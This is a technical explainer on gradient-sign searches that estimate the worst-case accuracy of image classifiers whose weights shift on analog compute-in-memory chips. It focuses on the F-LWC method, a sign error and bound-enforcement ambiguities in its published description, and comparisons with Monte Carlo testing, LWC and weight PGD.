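# Fast gradient-sign estimates of a neural network's worst-case accuracy under weight perturbation

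## What is worst-case accuracy under weight perturbation?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. An image classifier combines a picture's pixel values with its weights through layers of multiplications and additions to produce a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Accuracy is the share of examples in a fixed dataset that the network labels correctly. Changing the weights changes the scores, which can change some of the answers. Worst-case accuracy under weight perturbation is the lowest accuracy the network can have on that dataset when each weight can change by up to a stated amount.

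Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Unlike accuracy, the loss varies smoothly with the weights. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Training moves the weights against the gradient in small steps to lower the loss. Moving them along the gradient raises the loss, and most searches for damaging perturbations are based on this.

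*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists several reasons weights shift: rounding to fewer bits, compression, attacks that flip bits in memory, and deteriorating hardware. *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023) proposed the fast estimate F-LWC for analog memory, which gives the "stated amount" a physical meaning.

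### Why stored weights deviate

A conventional processor spends much of its energy moving weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A compute-in-memory chip avoids this by multiplying where the weights are stored. It uses a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a small programmable device at every crossing. Each device represents a weight by its conductance, which is how easily it passes current. In the standard design, the inputs are voltages on the horizontal wires, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on the vertical wires. The grid therefore multiplies a matrix by a vector in one step.

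The conductances never exactly match their intended values. Yan and colleagues distinguish spatial variation, which comes from fabrication defects, from temporal variation, which comes from randomness in the device material and gives slightly different results each time the same device is programmed. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), a study of language models on analog memory, lists the same kinds of causes for these larger networks: device variability, conductance drift and finite programming precision.

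Engineers limit the programming error with a loop called write-verify. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop for NeuRRAM, a chip with three million resistive cells. The programming circuit reads a cell and, if the conductance is too low, applies a weak voltage pulse to raise it. It then reads the cell again and makes each further pulse 0.1 volt stronger. If the conductance overshoots the target, the circuit reverses the polarity and works back down. The loop ends when the conductance is within 1 microsiemens of the target or after 30 reversals. For the image classifiers, conductances range from 1 to 40 microsiemens. With these settings, 99% of cells came within the accepted distance of their targets, and a cell needed 8.52 pulses on average.

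All this takes time, because the circuit has to treat every weight individually. *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) cites more than a week for programming a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier. The process keeps the deviation below 3% and the average accuracy loss below half a percentage point, which is reassuring, but the loss could be larger in the worst case.

### From a device tolerance to a bound on each weight

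One device rarely holds a whole weight. In the model that Yan and colleagues use, a weight of M bits occupies M/K devices of K bits each, much as a number occupies several digits. Device i, counting from zero, has a place value of 2^(iK). If write-verify keeps every device within a tolerance th of its target, the place values multiply the errors as well, and at worst all the errors point the same way. The perturbation bound ε, the most that one weight can shift, is therefore

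ε = th × (1 + 2^K + 2^(2K) + … + 2^(M−K)).

For an 8-bit weight on 2-bit devices, the place values are 1, 4, 16 and 64. They sum to 85, so ε is 85 times th on a scale where the weight runs from 0 to 255. The most significant device accounts for 64 of the 85. As a fraction of full scale, ε is a third of th (85/255), and the same holds for a 4-bit weight on the same devices (5/15).

Yan and colleagues set ε to 0.03 in their main experiments. They give the tolerance both as 0.1 and as 0.06, and they state the rescaled bound without deriving it. A third of 0.1 is 0.033 and a third of 0.06 is 0.02, so 0.03 is at least the right order of magnitude. As support, they cite *Two-step write-verify scheme and impact of the read noise* (2020), in which Shim, Seo and Yu brought the cells of a test array into the target ranges for 2 bits per cell within ten programming loops per step. Comparing values across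 papers requires checking their units. *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025) uses the same layout of 8-bit weights on 2-bit devices but measures deviation relative to a device's maximum conductance, so the factor of a third does not appear.

A hard limit of this kind is an idealisation. Within about a second of programming, NeuRRAM's cells relaxed by random amounts with an average standard deviation of 2.8 microsiemens, far more than the 1 microsiemens that write-verify had allowed. Wan and colleagues found the relaxation to be roughly Gaussian, which would put about seven in ten cells back outside the range. Three rounds of reprogramming cut the spread to about 2 microsiemens. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which simulates two kinds of memory device, notes that their programming error also depends on the value of the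 weight in a complicated way. The worst-case problem ignores both complications and gives every weight the same bound, so its answer describes a real chip only as well as that bound does.

### The formal problem

Write f for the network's architecture, W for its trained weights, and D for a dataset of pairs (x, t), each an input with its correct label. ΔW is the perturbation, one number for every weight. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, first posed the problem for these chips, and the 2023 paper keeps the same form:

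minimise over ΔW the number of pairs (x, t) in D for which f(W + ΔW, x) = t,

subject to max |ΔWᵢ| ≤ ε.

The worst-case accuracy is this minimum divided by the number of pairs in D. The permitted perturbed weights fill a box centred on the trained weights, with one dimension per weight and sides of length 2ε.

The same ΔW must apply to the whole dataset, because a chip holds one set of weights at a time. In the better-known problem of adversarial examples, by contrast, an attacker alters each input separately. A weight perturbation that ruins the recognition of cats may improve that of dogs, and only accuracy over the whole dataset matters. Worst-case accuracy can fall below chance, but the perturbation must make the network systematically wrong, not just scramble it, since a ten-class network that gives the same answer to every picture still scores 10% on a balanced dataset.

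This minimisation can't directly follow the gradient of the number of correct answers, because small weight changes usually leave that number the same. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 2.0 to 1.5. A small change to one weight may make the scores 1.99 and 1.51, but the answer is still correct. As a function of the weights, the count has flat stretches with jumps between them. Its gradient is zero on the flat stretches and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction in which to search. Worst-case searches therefore replace the count with a surrogate loss that has a usable gradient, as training does. However, the loss and the count can disagree, since a perturbation can raise the average loss enormously by making a few examples very wrong while most answers stay right.

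Brute-force search also fails. It would start with the corners of the box, the perturbations that move every weight by the full ε, up or down. If the loss were linear in the weights, one of the corners would be the worst perturbation, because each weight would do the most harm at one end of its range. But a box in k dimensions has 2^k corners. The smaller of the two image classifiers that Wan and colleagues ran on NeuRRAM has 23,170 parameters, so its number of corners is nearly 7,000 digits long. The larger has 274,461 parameters, and its number of corners is more than 82,000 digits long. Even checking every corner would not guarantee finding the worst perturbation, because real networks are not linear and the worst point may lie inside the box.

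Any practical search therefore tries only a tiny fraction of the possible perturbations, so it may overestimate worst-case accuracy but can never underestimate it. If a search finds a perturbation within the bound that reduces accuracy to 22%, the worst-case accuracy on that dataset is at most 22%, but another perturbation might reduce accuracy to 5%. We can rank search methods without knowing the true worst case, because the search that finds the lower accuracy for the same network, bound and data is closer to it. A low found accuracy establishes that the network is fragile, while a high one may mean that the network is robust or merely that the search was weak. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, draw the same distinction for simulated optical hardware, where random testing estimates how often large errors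 occur and a search gives a lower bound on how large they can get.

Yan and colleagues argued in 2022 that the worst case matters in medical devices, flight control and nuclear systems, however unlikely it is. Qin, Zheng and colleagues, including Yan, Hu and Shi, concede in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) that the most extreme configurations may be exceedingly rare and make an awkward engineering target. For training they prefer a low percentile, such as the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of programmed chips would reach. If programming errors are independent from device to device, the percentile is probably the better guide to what a buyer will get, but it depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. The worst case depends only on the bound on the errors, so it also covers correlated errors and deliberate tampering, but it includes combinations that no factory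 is ever likely to produce.

### Why random draws rarely help

The usual way to test such chips is Monte Carlo testing, which draws a random error for every device, measures accuracy, and repeats, often up to 10,000 times. This estimates average accuracy adequately but worst-case accuracy poorly, mostly for geometric reasons.

To a first approximation, a weight perturbation changes the loss by its length times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. Suppose the perturbation has a fixed length and a random direction in k dimensions. If one axis lies along the gradient, the cosine is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the k coordinates sum to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/k, and the cosine is typically about 1/√k in size. With a million weights, a random perturbation therefore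 typically has about a thousandth of the first-order effect of an equally long perturbation along the gradient, and half the time this effect lowers the loss.

Drawing more samples barely helps. Sun and colleagues show that the density of the cosine's absolute value x is proportional to (1 − x²)^((k−3)/2), which for large k is close to the positive half of a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√k. The best of 100,000 draws is a little over four standard deviations out, or a cosine of about 0.004 for a million weights. A cosine of 0.01 is ten standard deviations out, and the odds against it are around 10²³ to 1.

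For a box, the corner that raises the loss most, to first order, takes the sign of every slope and raises the loss by ε times the sum of their absolute values. A corner with random signs changes the loss by about ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. If all k slopes have equal size, the ratio of the random change to the largest increase is again 1/√k. The ratio is larger when a few weights carry most of the gradient, so random testing comes closer to the worst case.

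The argument above relies on the gradient at the trained weights, which training drives towards zero. In *SWIM*, Yan and colleagues take it to be exactly zero and work with second derivatives, the curvature of the loss. Curvature leads to much the same conclusion, because a random direction has the average curvature over all k dimensions, while a well-chosen one has the largest.

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, using 10,000 random perturbations of the same length. In 99.5% of the draws, the loss changed by less than 0.00007. They estimated that a perturbation of that length along the gradient would change the loss by 0.044, and they put the ratio between the two effects at more than 400. The random effects were nearly three times larger than the first-order formula predicts, so the formula is only approximate.

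Their larger comparison measures accuracy under gradient-based and random corruption of the weights. The gradient-based corruption computes the gradient once and moves every weight by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The random corruption also moves every weight by ε but picks the signs at random. Both are corners of the same box and differ only in their signs. The comparison uses ResNet-34, an image classifier with over 20 million weights, on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes).

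| Bound ε | ImageNet, random signs | ImageNet, gradient signs | CIFAR-10, random signs | CIFAR-10, gradient signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | within 0.1 of 72.5% | 62.2% | within 0.1 of 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | within 0.1 of 72.5% | 22.2% | within 0.1 of 94.3% | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

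At ε = 0.001, the ImageNet classifier appears undamaged under random-sign perturbation, but a gradient-sign perturbation of the same size removes more than two thirds of its correct answers. The ImageNet gradients came from the same validation images used for scoring. This is legitimate for a worst case defined on those images, but the measured accuracy may be too low for other images. For CIFAR-10, the gradients came from the training images, and the damage still carried over to the test images. The lowest entries, 0.1% and 10.0%, are the chance levels for 1,000 and ten classes. Accuracy can fall below chance, so even these are only upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy.

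The gap between random and gradient-sign corruption is also smaller than the cosine would suggest. With over 20 million weights, 1/√k is about 0.0002, so the first-order argument, taken literally, implies that random corruption needs a bound thousands of times larger to do the same damage. On ImageNet, a bound ten times larger is nearly enough. Accuracy is 30.3% under random corruption at 0.01, against 22.2% under gradient signs at 0.001. Presumably shifts of that size leave the region where the slopes at the starting point describe the loss, and enough noise of any kind ruins a network's accuracy. Random testing misses the most damage when the bound is small, though how small depends on the network. At ε = 0.01, a German–English translation model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 35.33 to 0.17 under gradient signs but only to 34.82 under random ones, while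 the language model hardly suffered from either.

The usual check on a Monte Carlo run, whether its statistics have settled, doesn't reveal any of this. Qin and colleagues warn that the average can look converged after 100,000 draws while the run still misses the worst failures by a wide margin. Yan and colleagues found the same with image classifiers in 2023. Even so, *Fully analogue in-memory neural computing via quantum tunneling effect* (2025) reports the lowest accuracy in 10,000 random trials as "worst-case accuracy". Under the formal definition, that number is a found accuracy, and random sampling is the kind of search least likely to come near the minimum.

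## How does a gradient-sign search work?

A gradient-sign search computes the slope of a loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a fixed distance up or down according to the sign of its slope, and repeats from the new position. The gradient-sign corruption in the table above takes a single step of length ε. F-LWC takes many smaller steps and replaces the training loss with one that follows the number of correct answers more closely.

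### The sign step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the trained weights and a a small perturbation, each a list of k numbers. To first order, adding a to the weights changes the loss by

a·g = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ.

The bound restricts each aᵢ to the range from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, and each aᵢ appears in only one term. We can therefore maximise the terms one at a time. The largest possible value of aᵢgᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which needs weight i to move the full ε in the direction of its slope. Doing this for every weight gives

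a = ε·sign(g), with a predicted rise of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₖ|).

For three weights with g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 0.03, the best perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03). The weights contribute 0.015, 0.006 and 0.0003 respectively, for a predicted rise of 0.0213. The third weight moves as far as the first but contributes less than 2% of the rise. Moving it doesn't limit how far the others can move, because the bound applies to each weight separately.

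Following the gradient itself would do worse here. Scaling it up until the first weight reaches its limit gives the perturbation (0.03, −0.012, 0.0006) and a rise of only 0.0174. The gradient is the best direction when the limit applies to the perturbation's overall length. When each weight has its own limit, following the gradient leaves most of the allowed change unused for every weight with a small slope, and a large network has many such weights.

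Sun and colleagues also worked out how far this one-step answer can fall short. They assume that the loss curves upwards throughout the box and that its slopes change by at most L per unit of distance. When every weight may move, their proof limits the largest possible rise to at most

1 + Lε / (2ḡ)

times the rise that the sign step actually produces, where ḡ is the average absolute slope. If the slopes barely change across the box, this ratio is close to 1 and a single step is nearly optimal. Near the end of training ḡ is small, so the ratio can be large and the guarantee weak. Real networks need not satisfy the first assumption either, and the result concerns the loss, not accuracy.

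The step also ignores the size of the gradient, so a search starting at well-trained weights, where slopes are tiny, moves as fast as any other. Multiplying the loss by a thousand, for example, leaves every sign unchanged. But when a slope is very close to zero, rounding error or the choice of examples may determine its sign, and the weight still moves the full distance.

### From input images to weights

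The sign step comes from work on adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from a linear score, a weighted sum of n pixel values, and allowed each pixel to change by at most ε. If the weights have average size m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same, so many invisible changes can add up to a wrong answer. They proposed that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same kind of perturbation to work, and they named the technique the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation and one step.

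The method is exact for logistic regression, which has two classes and a single linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Sign perturbations of 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

For a single picture, the sign step is also the worst-case weight perturbation of a logistic regression, because the score is linear in the weights too. Over a whole dataset it may not be, because the same weight perturbation applies to every picture. For example, lowering the weight of a pixel that is inked in both 3s and 7s harms one digit and helps the other. The sign step chooses the direction for each weight from the sign of the total slope at the starting point, but that sign can change as the weights move.

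Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the single step with repeated ones in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. At each step, their basic iterative method computes the gradient, changes each pixel by one grey level, and clips the result to within ε of the original image. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 16 grey levels, this gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach its limit. On an ImageNet classifier, the repeated steps produced more damaging images than the single step when ε was below 48 grey levels.

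An example shows why the extra steps and the clipping are useful. Suppose an output contains the product u × v of two weights in successive layers, with u = 0.015 and v = 0.5, and the search must minimize this product while changing each weight by at most ε = 0.03. Both slopes are positive at the start, so a single full step lowers the weights to −0.015 and 0.47, and the product becomes −0.00705. The minimum is −0.00795, at u = −0.015 and v = 0.53, because raising v lowers the product once u is negative.

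With steps of 0.01, the search detects the change after two steps, when u has passed zero, and v reverses direction. Three steps, just enough to cover the distance ε, give −0.00735. Seven steps reach the minimum, with u clipped at its limit from the fourth step onwards.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) identified the iterated method as essentially projected gradient descent, a standard technique for optimising within limits. They started each run from a random point in the box, so repeated runs could end in different places. F-LWC always starts from zero perturbation, so a second run on the same data in the same order repeats the first.

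Around 2020, researchers began applying these methods to weights. Sun and colleagues used the single-step method. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) added damaging weight perturbations to training that already used adversarial images. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gave each layer its own bound and analysed how much a perturbation can shrink one class's lead over another. Yan and colleagues use an existing weight PGD attack as a baseline. They present F-LWC as an application of the fast gradient sign method, though its repeated small steps are closer to the method of Kurakin and colleagues.

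### A surrogate loss that follows the count

The natural surrogate for the count of correct answers is the margin, the correct class's score minus the best wrong score. It is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Cutting it off at zero gives the surrogate loss for one example:

p = max{correct score − best wrong score, 0}.

The search minimizes the sum of p over the dataset, where p is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, or zero if that difference is negative. For example, a correct score of 2.0 and a best wrong score of 1.5 contribute 0.5 to the sum. Once a wrong class overtakes the correct one, p is zero and stays zero under small changes to the weights, so only examples that the network still answers correctly determine which way the weights move.

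By contrast, a search that raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, puts most of its effort into examples that the network already gets wrong. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and its slope with respect to the correct class's score is that probability minus 1. The size of the slope is therefore 0.001 for an example that the network gets right with 99.9% confidence, and 0.99 for one where it assigns the correct class a probability of 1%.

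The margin also suits the sign step. Tsai and colleagues prove that changing each of the final layer's weights by up to ε can change a margin by at most 2ε times the sum of that layer's inputs, which are never negative in the networks they study. For one picture and one rival class, a sign step reaches this limit exactly by lowering every weight that feeds the correct class's score and raising every weight that feeds the rival's.

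Even with the cut-off, the total margin is only a surrogate for the number of wrong answers, so the search can favour a change that produces fewer errors. For example, lowering ten margins from 5 to 4 reduces the total by 10 and changes no answers, while lowering four margins from 0.5 to 0 reduces it by only 2 but makes four answers wrong. A later step may also restore an answer that had become wrong, and that example then rejoins the search.

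Yan and colleagues chose their surrogate from a list of seven objectives. They cite empirical results for the choice but publish no comparison. The list comes almost unchanged from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which compares the objectives for attacks on images. Carlini and Wagner found a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst objectives and ranked cross-entropy last. The best was a cut-off margin on the raw scores, before the softmax function converts them to probabilities.

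Only part of that evidence applies here. Carlini and Wagner minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the attack objective. They attributed cross-entropy's poor results to its gradient, which is tiny near the original image and then grows exponentially, so no fixed weighting works for the whole search. LWC has such a weighting, but F-LWC doesn't, and a sign step discards the gradient's overall size anyway. For F-LWC, the better argument for the margin is how it divides effort between examples. Raw scores are also numerically safer, because when a network is almost certain of its answer, the slopes of the softmax probabilities can be so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which leaves no sign for the step to use.

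### The sign error in the published formula

The formula that Yan and colleagues print for their chosen surrogate is the other way round:

max{best wrong score − correct score, 0}, to be minimised.

The table compares the two versions on one correctly answered example and one mistake.

| Example | Correct score | Best wrong score | Correct − best wrong, cut off at 0 | Best wrong − correct, cut off at 0 (as printed) |
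|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answered wrongly | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

The printed version of the formula is zero for every correct answer, so only the network's existing mistakes contribute a gradient, and minimising the formula corrects them. One network that Yan and colleagues test is a digit classifier with 99.12% accuracy. There, the search would use fewer than 1% of the pictures and would push the weights towards higher accuracy.

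The error probably arose when Yan and colleagues borrowed the formula from Carlini and Wagner's list, where t is the class that the attacker wants the network to choose. Minimising "best other score minus score of t" pushes the network towards t. Yan and colleagues use t for the correct label, so minimising the same expression pushes the network towards the correct label. This explanation is supported by a second error, in an item of the original list that takes the logarithm of 2F − 2, where F is a probability. The logarithm is undefined because 2F − 2 is never positive, yet Yan and colleagues reprinted the expression in 2022 with the raw score in place of F.

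The 2023 paper reverses the sign of every item in the list. This corrects the margins but makes the cross-entropy item wrong, because minimising the 2022 version already raised the loss. The paper then selects the old formula, with its sign unchanged, and F-LWC's algorithm refers to that formula. The stated condition for a valid surrogate is also faulty. It requires the surrogate to be at least zero exactly when the answer is correct, but a quantity cut off at zero is never negative, so it is at least zero for wrong answers too. For the reversed margin, "greater than zero" would work.

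For F-LWC, Yan and colleagues report that the search found accuracies between 0% and about 11%. A search that repairs mistakes would hardly produce such low accuracies, so their code must have differed from the printed formula. It could have minimised the reversed margin, or it could have kept the printed formula and maximised it. Maximising the printed formula also does damage, but only examples that are already wrong drive the search, so correct answers change only as a side effect. The two repairs can lead to different perturbations, and it is unclear from the published results which one the code used. The reversed margin is the better choice for a reimplementation because it matches the stated aim of reducing the number of correct answers.

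### F-LWC's algorithm, line by line

The algorithm takes the network f, its trained weights W, a training dataset D, the surrogate p, the bound ε and the step size η.

1. Set ΔW to zero for every weight.
2. Set the number of passes through the dataset to ε/η.
3. In each pass, take the mini-batches of D in turn. A mini-batch is a small group of examples that the computer processes together.
4. Split the mini-batch into inputs and labels.
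5. Run the inputs through the network with weights W + ΔW to get the output scores.
6. Compute the surrogate loss from the scores and labels.
7. Replace ΔW with ΔW − η·sign(gradient of the surrogate loss).
8. After the last pass, return ΔW.

The found accuracy is then the accuracy of the network with weights W + ΔW. Step 7 has a minus sign where the derivation above had a plus, because the search lowers a margin instead of raising a loss. The algorithm takes the gradient with respect to W, not ΔW, but the two gradients are equal because the network depends only on the sum W + ΔW.

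Steps 2, 3 and 7 together can let a weight move further than ε. In the accompanying text, Yan and colleagues say that ΔW grows by η at a time until its largest entry reaches ε, which takes about ε/η iterations. If each iteration is one update, ε/η moves of length η can't carry a weight further than ε. But the printed loops make one update per mini-batch, and they contain no projection to keep ΔW within the bound.

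With ε = 0.03 and η = 0.001, the search makes 30 passes, or 1,500 updates if the dataset has 50 mini-batches. A weight whose slope keeps the same sign throughout would move by 1.5, which is 50 times ε. Even a weight that moved up or down at random would typically end about √1,500 × 0.001, or 0.039, from its starting point, which is still more than ε. Accuracy measured outside the ε range gives no bound on the worst-case accuracy within it.

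Yan and colleagues state that F-LWC's perturbations adhere strictly to the bound, so their code presumably enforced it somehow. At least three versions would fit that statement:

- **One update per pass.** The program adds up the gradients of all mini-batches before taking each step, which makes 30 updates in total. Projection is unnecessary.
- **Stopping at the bound.** The program updates after every mini-batch and stops when any weight reaches ε. With one consistently signed slope, this happens after 30 updates, before the search has seen all 50 mini-batches once.
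- **Projection.** The program makes all 1,500 updates and clips ΔW after each. This is weight PGD with a zero start and a margin loss.

These are three different searches. The second needs about a fiftieth of the computation of the others. The first and third compute the same number of gradients, but they can move the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose the surrogate's slopes for one weight are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 on three equally large mini-batches. Their sum is positive, so a single step based on all three lowers the weight. Three separate steps lower it once and raise it twice, which raises it overall, because each step uses only the sign of the slope and moves the weight by the same amount however small the slope is.

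A missing projection is easy to overlook in a paper. In their summary of the iterated image attack, Carlini and Wagner clip each step instead of the accumulated change, and this has no effect when the steps are shorter than ε.

### What a faithful implementation needs

On the safest reading, each iteration of F-LWC computes the gradient of the reversed margin over the whole dataset, takes one sign step of size η, and clips every entry of ΔW to the range from −ε to ε. Clipping has no effect in the first ε/η steps, but it allows the search to continue after them. The extra steps can matter. If a weight's slope points the wrong way for just one of 30 steps, the weight makes 29 moves in one direction and one in the other, so its total change is 0.028 instead of 0.03. Kurakin and colleagues allow about a quarter more steps, which would let it recover.

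The clipping should come after the update, not inside the network function. Carlini and Wagner explain that with clipping inside the function, the slope is zero once a value has passed its limit, so it gives no indication that moving the value back would help. They also warn that clipping after the update can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from step to step. F-LWC avoids this problem because its plain sign steps carry no momentum.

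The program should also keep the most damaging perturbation it finds. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version of projected gradient descent for images that returns the perturbation with the highest loss, even if it isn't the last one. To estimate worst-case accuracy, the program should instead keep the perturbation that leaves the fewest correct answers. Tracking this takes almost no extra computation, since each pass already computes every example's scores before the step. Only the final perturbation needs an extra evaluation.

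The sign function needs a rule for slopes of exactly zero, which are common here because the surrogate is flat for every wrong answer and many networks contain units that output zero for some inputs. In PyTorch, which Yan and colleagues used, the sign of zero is zero, so the weight doesn't change. Tsai and colleagues define it as +1, which is harmless in their proofs. In F-LWC, that definition would steadily decrease every weight with a zero slope. If all the answers became wrong, it would decrease every weight in the network, even though zero slopes don't indicate which way to move.

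Yan and colleagues don't specify exactly which parameters the search perturbs. Normalisation layers rescale the signals between other layers, and Sun and colleagues found them the most sensitive part of a ResNet-34. If a chip normalises in its digital circuits, perturbing these layers' parameters exaggerates the damage that analog errors can do. The normalisation layers also need to use the statistics stored during training. If the program recalculates them from each mini-batch, as in training, it tests a different network from the one on the chip.

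Rounding can undo the perturbation. Two of the networks that Yan and colleagues test have 4-bit weights, with 16 levels spaced 1/15 (about 0.067) of full scale apart. If the bound of 0.03 is a fraction of full scale, it is less than half that spacing, so a program that rounds W + ΔW to the nearest level recovers the original weights. The program therefore has to add the perturbation after rounding, as happens on the chip. The signals between layers are also rounded, and a rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, which would stop the gradient from passing through. The usual remedy is to keep the rounding when computing the scores and ignore it when computing the gradient.

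The algorithm uses training data to search for a perturbation. The perturbation it finds still gives a valid upper limit on the worst-case accuracy for other images, but searching directly on the images used for scoring would usually give a lower, tighter limit.

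## How much time does a gradient-sign search save?

In 2023, Yan and colleagues timed F-LWC on four image classifiers. It took 2.1 to 28.7 minutes per network on a Titan Xp, a graphics card from 2017. That was 2.0 to 2.6 times faster than LWC, the search they had published a year earlier, and roughly 430 to 900 times faster than 100,000 rounds of Monte Carlo testing. The true speedup over LWC is probably larger, because the published LWC times seem to leave out most of the work that LWC requires.

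### How LWC works

F-LWC controls the size of the perturbation by counting steps. LWC, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the size part of the objective. It looks for the ΔW that minimises

c × (total surrogate loss over the dataset) + (max |ΔWᵢ| − ε),

where c is a positive constant that sets the exchange rate between damage and size. For ConvNet, a small classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures, they chose c = 0.00001. Enlarging the largest weight change from 0.02 to 0.03 then adds 0.01 to the second term, so it pays only if it lowers the total surrogate loss by more than 1,000. With a larger c, smaller gains in damage are enough, and the search ends with a lower accuracy and a larger perturbation.

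Since ε is a constant here, it has no effect on the gradient, so a single optimisation keeps ΔW within the bound only if c has the right value, which isn't known in advance. On LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, Yan and colleagues observed that the final perturbation grows steadily with c, which makes a binary search possible. The program runs the whole optimisation with one value of c. If the largest weight change exceeds ε, it tries a smaller c, and otherwise a larger one, until it finds the largest c that keeps the change within the bound. The accuracy at that c is LWC's estimate.

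Every trial is a complete optimisation with Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the step for each weight. Yan and colleagues chose values of c from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³, depending on the network. Eight trials, each halving that range on a logarithmic scale, would fix c to within 7%. But all six published values are exact powers of ten, so unless they were rounded, the search was coarser and may have taken only about three trials.

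These values also give a hint about the sign error in the published surrogate. For one of the larger networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, c is 10⁻⁹. With that value, a perturbation that reaches 0.03 is better than no perturbation only if it lowers the total surrogate loss by 30 million, or 600 for each of the 50,000 training pictures. The reversed margin can't fall below zero, and a trained classifier's margins are normally far below 600. So either the optimisation stopped far from the minimum of the objective, or the code used a loss with no lower bound, such as the printed formula maximised instead of minimised.

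### Weight PGD, the other gradient baseline

Tsai and colleagues built weight PGD by adapting the iterated image attack of Mądry and colleagues. It starts from the trained weights and repeats the update

ΔW ← clip(ΔW + α × sign(gradient of the cross-entropy), −ε, ε),

where α is the step size. They ran it for 100 or 200 steps. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, 200 steps cut accuracy from 58.73% to 13.08% at a bound of only 0.001. From a bound of 0.0019 upwards, accuracy stayed at 10%, the chance level.

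Weight PGD is therefore also a gradient-sign search, and each of its steps takes about as long as one of F-LWC's. Any difference in their running times must come from the number of steps or details of the code.

Yan and colleagues "slightly modify" the method for their comparison and describe it as a search for the smallest perturbation that makes an attack succeed. Tsai and colleagues' version instead fixes the bound in advance. The 2022 and 2023 papers don't explain the modification or give the baseline's number of steps, so the baseline's results are weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned weight PGD would do.

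### The published measurements

All the measurements below use a perturbation bound of 0.03. LeNet and ConvNet have 4-bit weights and layer inputs, while ResNet-18 and VGG-16, an older and larger image classifier, have 8-bit ones. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, so random guessing would be 0.5% accurate. The Monte Carlo column gives the lowest accuracy among 100,000 random draws per network. Yan and colleagues didn't publish F-LWC results for the two full ImageNet classifiers.

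| Network and dataset | Unperturbed | Monte Carlo | Weight PGD | LWC | F-LWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% | 11.31% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% | 1.51% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% | 2.03% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% | – |
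| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% | – |

The running times, in minutes, are as follows.

| Network and dataset | Monte Carlo | Weight PGD | LWC | F-LWC | LWC ÷ F-LWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 900 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,700 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5,400 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 14,400 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 28.7 | 2.1 |
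| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 231,000 | 1,980 | 2,880 | – | – |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 313,800 | 2,530 | 3,820 | – | – |

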